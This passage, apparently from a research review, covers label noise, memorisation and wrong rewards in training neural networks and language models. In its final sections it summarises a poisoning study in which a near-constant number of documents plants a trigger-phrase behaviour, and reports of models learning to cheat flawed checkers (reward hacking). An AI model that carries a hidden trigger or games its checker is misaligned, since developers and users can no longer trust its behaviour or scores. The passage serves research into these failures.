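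They also report an early lead for wrong labels on the MNIST digits, but the numbers do not show memorisation. A network that has memorised nothing still matches a random wrong label by chance, at one-ninth of its error rate (last column).

| Wrong labels in training data | Passes through the data | Correct labels matched | Wrong labels matched | Wrong labels matched by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
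| 5% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.3% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.1% | 5.7% | 5.8% |

After one pass, the network predicted the correct classes less accurately than random guessing would. Chance cannot explain the arithmetic result in the same way, because a random guess there matches fewer than 1% of the labels. Liu and Lu add that the effect may weaken or vanish when each step uses only a small batch of examples, as most practical training does.

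In these experiments, once a network was wide enough to fit every label, making it wider raised its accuracy on new sums or left it unchanged. But networks trained with plain gradient descent rarely learned the rule. With stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, a network had to be wider to fit the noise. Accuracy levelled off below 100% with two of the activation functions. A network that had to treat the two numbers identically could not fit the random errors, and its accuracy went up and down as it got wider.

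### A correct rule behind wrong answers

With 80% of the labels wrong, the networks answered new sums poorly, but their weights still contained the rule. This is less surprising given that the wrong labels are spread over 112 possible answers, which makes the correct answer to a sum 28 times as likely to be its label as any particular wrong answer.

To find the rule, Liu and Lu plotted each hidden unit's weights against the numbers from 0 to 112 and found that they formed waves. A known solution for units that square their input shows how waves can be used to add two numbers. If a unit responds to the numbers with cos A and cos B, the square of their sum includes the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The term cos(A + B) depends only on the sum of the two numbers. Each unit then adds a wave to the scores of all 113 possible answers, with a peak at or near the correct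 one. Across many units with different frequencies and offsets, the peaks reinforce one another at the correct answer and the other terms cancel.

Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit of a trained network. The filtered network solved new sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The removed frequencies, used as a separate network, still matched many of the wrong labels but solved few new sums. A similar filter on a transformer's output layer cut the share of wrong training labels that the model matched from 100% to 37% and raised its accuracy on new sums from 77% to 88%.

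A network can fit the noise before it learns the rule, and it can also learn the rule without using it in its answers. Poor test accuracy after training on noisy labels therefore does not prove that the network failed to learn the pattern. Recovering the pattern with the filter depends on knowing that waves solve modular addition, and nobody has a comparable description for photographs of birds. Accuracy improved much less when Liu and Lu instead kept whole units, selected by a general measure of their influence on the output. The rule and the memorised labels were spread over many of the same units.

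### A spectral sign of memorisation

Researchers usually detect memorisation by comparing training and test accuracy, which requires correct test labels. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, looked for a sign in the training gradients themselves. For each training example they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer. They subtracted the average gradient and measured how the remaining variation is distributed over different directions. If the kth direction accounts for a share v_k of the total, the effective rank is

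exp(−(v₁ ln v₁ + v₂ ln v₂ + …)).

This measure equals N if the variation is spread evenly over N directions, and 1.4 if one direction accounts for 90% of the variation and another for 10%. It differs from the effective ranks used for benign overfitting. A wrong label produces a gradient unlike those of similar images, so fitting many wrong labels should spread the variation over more directions.

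In standard image networks trained on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the effective rank rose during training, then fell after the networks fitted the wrong labels. The peak on CIFAR-10 grew with the noise rate, from 29 with the original labels to 63 with 20% wrong labels and 97 with 60%.

Bathula and Joshi then measured how much removing one example lowers the effective rank at the peak. When half of the labels were wrong, mislabelled examples made up 92% to 96% of the 100 examples with the largest effect in convolutional networks, and 69% in a vision transformer. With human labels, about 40% of which were wrong, the share was 94%.

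As a general detector, however, the measure is weak. A standard test is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, where guessing gives 0.5. The measure scored between 0.60 and 0.81 with random flips and 0.61 with human labels. The ordinary training loss, which costs almost nothing to compute, did better in the three single runs for which the paper gives a comparison:

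| Network and dataset | Effect on effective rank | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

An advantage of the measure is that it also picks out wrong labels that the network has already fitted, which therefore have a low loss. In a separate test, these examples had an average effect of 0.075, compared with 0.005 for ordinary correct examples and slightly below zero for correct examples with a high loss. The rise in effective rank often began before test accuracy fell, but it can't yet be used to decide when to stop training, because Bathula and Joshi defined the start of the rise relative to the peak, which is known only after training has finished.

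### Stopping early

In practice, early stopping means checking accuracy on held-out examples during training and keeping the model that scores best. The held-out labels need not be perfect. Uniform random flips do not change which model scores best on a large held-out set, though systematic human errors can.

An alternative is to penalise the squared distance between the weights and their starting values, since the theorem of Li and colleagues shows that fitting the noise requires a large distance. This works like ridge regression centred on the starting values.

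Like adversarial training, early stopping tends to leave both wrong labels and correct but unusual examples unfitted, so the model can fail to learn the rare examples that matter most for worst-group error. Early stopping may still help on shifted data, because among the satellite-image models, only those that fitted every noisy label became less accurate on shifted data as they became more accurate on familiar data.

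### Separate parameters for the label errors

Another remedy uses extra parameters, separate from the network, to absorb the label noise. In *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) added a correction sᵢ for each training example i and fitted the network's output plus sᵢ to the given label. After training, they discard the corrections and keep the network.

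The form of the correction makes overfitting less likely, even though extra parameters would normally make it worse and the network could still fit every label by itself. Each entry of sᵢ is u² − v², where u and v both start at about 10⁻⁸. The gradient for u is proportional to u, so u grows exponentially with the example's accumulated error. When u² reaches 1 for one example, it is only 10⁻⁸ for an example with half as much accumulated error. The corrections therefore stay negligible for most examples and become large where the network's prediction persistently differs from the label.

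In a linear model, this procedure leads to the solution that fits all labels exactly while minimising

½‖w‖² + λ(|s₁| + … + |sₙ|),

where λ depends on the starting size of u and v and on their learning rate. The sum of absolute values favours a few large corrections, for the same reason that basis pursuit uses few features. Liu and colleagues proved that the method recovers the true weights and all the label errors exactly if

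k²R < n/(4μ),

where k is the number of wrong labels, R is the number of independent directions in the data and μ ≥ 1 measures how much any single example stands out. For n = 50,000, R = 10 and μ = 1, this allows 35 wrong labels, or 0.07%. The experiments used far noisier data. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and includes the strongest rival in that comparison, early-learning regularisation (ELR), which discourages the network from fitting noisy labels late in training.

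| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | ELR | Separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.3% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| 80% | 59.3% | 73.9% | 68.3% |

On a million clothing photographs with labels taken from web pages, the method raised accuracy from 69.1% to 73.5%. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.0 hours, compared with 0.9 for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues did not report results for small groups. A correction can absorb the correct label of a rare example as easily as a wrong label, so the method may share this weakness with early stopping.

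### A linear classifier on features learned without labels

Wrong labels cannot distort features that a network learns without labels, for example by recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. If training then fits only a linear classifier on these features, label noise can affect only the last layer. Under the earlier formula for least squares with independent features, noise with variance σ² adds about 1% of σ² to the test error when there are 512 features and 50,000 labelled examples (512/(50,000 − 513)). Training does not need to stop early, because the classifier has too few parameters to memorise random errors.

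This protection depends on having many more examples than features. With 600 labelled examples, the same formula gives 5.9σ² because the model is close to the error peak. The approach also fails if the features leave out what determines the label, or if the wrong labels follow a pattern. For example, if annotators label most seaplanes as boats, a linear classifier will learn to do the same.

### Why fresh label noise can help

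Some training methods, such as label-noise gradient descent, flip labels on purpose. The stored labels are correct, but at each step every label has a small probability η of being flipped for that step only. With η = 0.1 and 2,000 steps, each example has its correct label in about 1,800 steps. If 10% of the stored labels are wrong, those examples have the wrong label in all 2,000 steps. A permanently wrong label pushes the weights in the same direction throughout training, whereas later steps with the correct label largely undo the effect of a temporary flip.

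Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, explained why fresh label flips can do more than cancel out. They used the two-patch data again, but with correct labels and a signal so weak that nq² is small. Ordinary gradient descent then memorises the noise patches before it learns the signal. Its training loss falls to near zero, but its test error stays at 24% or more.

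Redrawing the label flips each time an example is used limits this memorisation. A training step increases the memorised weight when the label is correct and reduces it when the label is flipped. As the network fits the example's correct label better, the increases get smaller and the reductions get larger. They balance on average when the output reaches ln((1 − η)/η), where η is the flip probability. For η = 0.1, this output is 2.2, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 90%. The memorised weight then fluctuates around a constant level.

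The signal weight keeps growing because it responds to all n examples at once, so the flips average out within each step. Compounding also helps to explain why the signal weight and the memorised weights behave differently. Each step in this network changes a weight by a percentage of its current size, so a weight that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends 1% lower. The memorised weights go through many such swings, but the signal weight goes through hardly any. Huang and colleagues proved that the test error falls to at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, which is small if the dimension d is much larger than n². The training loss never approaches zero, so this method should not aim for a low training loss. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise, fresh flips helped more as the added noise became stronger.

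A 2026 analysis found a further effect, on the features themselves. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, studied a very wide linear network in which both layers learn and each step adds fresh noise of +σ or −σ to a numerical label. Let w be the incoming weights of a hidden unit and a its outgoing weight. A step of size t on an example x with prediction error e changes ‖w‖² − a² by exactly

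t²e²(a²‖x‖² − (w·x)²).

Because a starts very small, this change is usually negative, and the incoming weights shrink. Without noise, the error e soon goes to zero and the shrinking stops, so the network keeps nearly its original random features. Fresh noise keeps e away from zero, so the incoming weights keep shrinking until the network leaves the regime in which its features are almost fixed. The weights then turn towards the true solution.

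Fresh noise with flip rates between 5% and 20% raised the test accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues used neither weight decay nor momentum in this comparison, so the gain might be smaller with the usual training settings. Both analyses also assume that the stored labels are correct. If a stored label is wrong, fresh flips at a rate of 10% still leave it wrong in nine steps out of ten.

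## Noisy data and spurious cues in language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, it then learns from a much smaller set of examples, or from rewards for its own answers. The results on interpolation apply mainly to fine-tuning, because pretraining supplies far more labels than a model can fit.

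### Interpolation in pretraining and fine-tuning

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 had processed 3,896 billion tokens by the end of its main pretraining stage. Each token is a label for the text before it, so the model had about 560 labels per parameter. The model also cannot fit the data exactly wherever the same words continue differently in different documents. If a model trains on a document only once, its loss on that document just before the update is in effect a test loss.

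Language models can memorise text that recurs on many web pages without interpolating all of their pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set.

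Parameters usually far outnumber labels in fine-tuning, the reverse of pretraining. Even a small language model such as GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has 12,400 parameters per label when fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, and training usually repeats each example several times. Tänzer and colleagues found in 2022 that when the language model BERT is fine-tuned on noisy labels, it first fits the main pattern, then settles, and then memorises the errors. Many small networks follow the same order. But many fine-tuning runs make only two or three passes through the data, so they may end before the model fits every label.

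### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three kinds of noise at rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. The first replaces the correct output with a wrong one: the opposite sentiment for a review, another question's answer, or an unrelated French sentence. The second adds typing errors to about 10% of the words in an input, and the third adds grammatical errors at a rate of about 15%. The training sets contain 10,000 to 20,000 examples. The paper measures performance on clean test data, using accuracy for sentiment, word overlap for question answering, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

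| Task | Model | Clean data | 20% wrong outputs | 30% wrong outputs | 40% wrong outputs | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
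| Questions | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong outputs did much more harm than errors in the input. Grammatical and typing errors changed most scores by a point or two and sometimes raised them. The gains are consistent with the theory that input noise acts like a mild ridge penalty, but they are too small and irregular to confirm it.

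On the two-class sentiment task, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example would be about 80%, 70% and 60% accurate at noise rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. Qwen2 did much better than this at 20% and 30% noise, and slightly worse at 40%. This suggests that the models mostly learned what the majority of labels had in common and failed as that majority shrank.

Individual scores in the table are unreliable. Llama-2 appears to do better with 30% wrong sentiment labels than with none, and better on questions with 40% wrong labels than with 30%. When the researchers repeated the 40% sentiment experiment with three other random seeds, Llama-2's accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Scores also depend on which labels are flipped. The GPT-2 score of 75.5% in the table comes from flipping labels chosen for their influence on the model, whereas random flips left its accuracy at 82.3%.

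Label noise changed the models' later layers most, where most of the information about the task is. The researchers measured this with an index that equals 1 when two models arrange the test examples the same way. Two sentiment models trained on clean data with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while a model trained with label noise and one trained without it could score as low as 0.11 to 0.42. The early layers and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, changed little. This fits the idea that features learned without the noisy labels survive fine-tuning. The study cannot show whether memorisation caused the loss of accuracy, because it does not report how many wrong training labels the models fitted.

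Training fewer parameters might limit memorisation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites 2024 work by Kim and colleagues, which found that methods that train only a small set of added parameters were generally more robust to label noise. The paper's own test does not support this, since with 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with such a method and 75.5% when training adjusted every parameter.

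### A formatting cue that triggers web search

A language model trained as an agent can call tools, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would learn to call a tool because of an irrelevant cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from Python. In each run they added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions. The reward depended only on the final answer.

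In a counterfactual test, the agent received each new mathematics question twice, once with the cue and once without, so any systematic difference in its use of search came from the cue. The table gives the search rate on DeepMath, a set of hard problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

| Cue in training | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
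|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Label resembling a web index entry | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

For agents trained without any cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by less than two percentage points. Final accuracy would have been a poor way to detect the problem, because an agent can search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. With the web index label, the agent searched on 40% of the GSM8K questions, yet its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label.

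As with the two duck photographs, the training data did not determine which feature to use, because the cue and the need for search always occurred together and no minority examples had one without the other. When Yang and colleagues weakened the correlation between the formatting instruction and the need for search, the increase in search on DeepMath fell from 21.7 points at a correlation of 100% to 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%. It was zero at 70%, and about two points or less at 60% and 50%. This suggests a threshold, but each figure comes from a single training run of 30 steps.

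Programming cues had little effect when attached to the mathematics questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited competence at mathematics. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics, so it may never have learned a habit that the cue could trigger. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues attached to the factual questions raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. However, only one of the two tasks improved, so the effect of competence is hard to separate from that of other differences between the tasks.

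As a remedy, a second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. This reduced the search rate on mathematics questions to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and did not lower accuracy overall. Accuracy for this remedy was reported only on mathematics, where the agent does not need to search, so the results do not show whether it still searched when it should. The experiments support the theory that models exploit a strong spurious feature when doing so carries no penalty. They cannot test the memorisation argument, because Yang and colleagues did not vary model size or measure which training examples the agent had memorised.

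### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, language models are often trained by sampling a group of answers to each question and rewarding the correct ones. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If a share η of the rewards flips at random, a correct answer receives 1 − η on average and a wrong one receives η. The difference is 1 − 2η, the same factor by which random flips shrink the average signal in classification. At η = 0.4 the model should still learn in the right direction, at about a fifth of the usual strength, and at η = 0.5 it should learn nothing.

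In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards and 4.8% before training. That conclusion does not fully explain the results, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% of the rewards were flipped. In other work with a fixed training budget, models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

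Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more harmful. When a flawed checker also rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The word is a spurious feature of the reward, and the model found it by trial and error. Gupta and Joshi argue that the harm depends more on whether a model can find and reproduce an error than on how often the error occurs. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

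Wrong answer keys are a different kind of noise, because they reward the same wrong answer every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a training set of supposedly wrong answers that had seemed to do little harm. They found that at least 16.4% of the answers were correct, and removed them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10.0 points lower than when trained on correct ones, and about the same or lower than when rewarded for any answer in the right format. With 10% wrong answers, the average loss was 1.5 points. At 50%, five algorithms meant to stabilise training or correct for noise all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

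The model had generated the wrong answers itself, so it already tended to give them. It earned 149% more reward when graded against the wrong answer key than against the correct one, and training reinforced its existing mistakes. This is an extreme case of the input-dependent noise studied in classification, and the factor 1 − 2η does not describe it.

Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five large models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected set than when trained on the original. These results show that persistent, systematic errors harm even very large models. They do not show whether the models interpolated the wrong answers, and they cover only tasks with a checkable answer.

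### Why random rewards help some models

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, yet they can raise test scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding each answer with a probability of 50%, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when only correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

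The contrast may arise because this training reinforces habits a model already has, which helps only if those habits are good. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and these answers were correct more often than the others. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 95%. To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the models begin every answer with a statement that they would use Python. This alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

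Random rewards push every answer up and down equally often, so something else must favour the model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far training can change a token's probability, often to 20% in either direction. Once a token has risen past its limit, clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which it can never reach, so on average its probability keeps rising. In training runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

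Other researchers dispute this explanation:

- Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to memorised test problems. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account. In a model that had seen the test problems, training with spurious rewards made the answers more predictable to the model while making the questions less predictable.
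- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the direct effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for chance to reward.
- Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems, which memorised test answers cannot explain. They also gave two versions of OLMo-2 exactly the same answers and the same random rewards. The later version had trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected text. It gained 4.5 points on average from the earlier version's answers, while the earlier version gained 0.6. The quality of the rewarded answers therefore cannot be the only cause.

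One of the 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and accounts for almost all of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each. With the later version's own answers, the average gain was 13.7 points and was spread more evenly across runs. Random rewards thus make training resemble a random walk that sometimes reaches a much better model, and only someone who has the correct answers can tell which run did so. This may also reconcile the results with the unstable training that Wu and colleagues observed.

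In all these accounts, the outcome depends on what a model learned in pretraining, so a gain in one model family may not appear in another. The experiments cannot test whether interpolating noise is harmless, because the rewards are redrawn each time, which leaves no fixed wrong labels to memorise.

### Errors in preference labels

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model on their choices. The usual reward model gives each answer a score and predicts that the first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. If people prefer the first answer 90% of the time, d is 2.2. If a random 20% of the recorded choices are flipped, the first answer wins only 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of the time, and d falls to 1.05. With enough data, the random errors in this example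 roughly halve the difference in scores but don't change which answer scores higher.

Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer when they are unsure, length becomes a spurious feature that the reward model can learn, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of preference-based reinforcement learning in which errors that depended on features of the options significantly weakened a leading noise-resistant method in some settings. In those settings, a method with no explicit correction for noise often did better. This supports distinguishing random from input-dependent noise, but it is little evidence of how often human annotators make such errors.

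A language model can also judge the answers in place of a person, much as a weaker model supplies the labels in weak-to-strong training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Number and share of corrupted documents

The noise rates above are shares of the training data, but for a rare pattern, the number of bad examples can matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a fixed number of corrupted documents. About 250 were enough to change the behaviour of every model, although the largest trained on more than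 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The changed behaviour appeared only when the input contained a particular phrase, and ordinary documents contain no information about how to respond to that phrase. More clean text therefore reduces the corrupted share of the whole dataset but not the corrupted share of the relevant examples. In contrast, more accurate text does dilute false claims about a common subject. If 10,000 accurate documents cover the subject, 250 false ones make up 2.4% of the total, and with 20 times as many accurate documents they make up 0.12%. This is similar to the worst-case theory of label noise, in which an adversary needs only enough bad examples to match the number of clean ones of a rare type.

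The experiment supports the view that a model can learn a rare pattern with no loss of average performance. It cannot show how much harm scattered, accidental errors do, and it tested only a narrow behaviour.

A small share of flawed data can matter in fine-tuning too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models learned from another model's worked answers, 1.2% of which contained attempts to cheat the checker. During later reinforcement learning, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.
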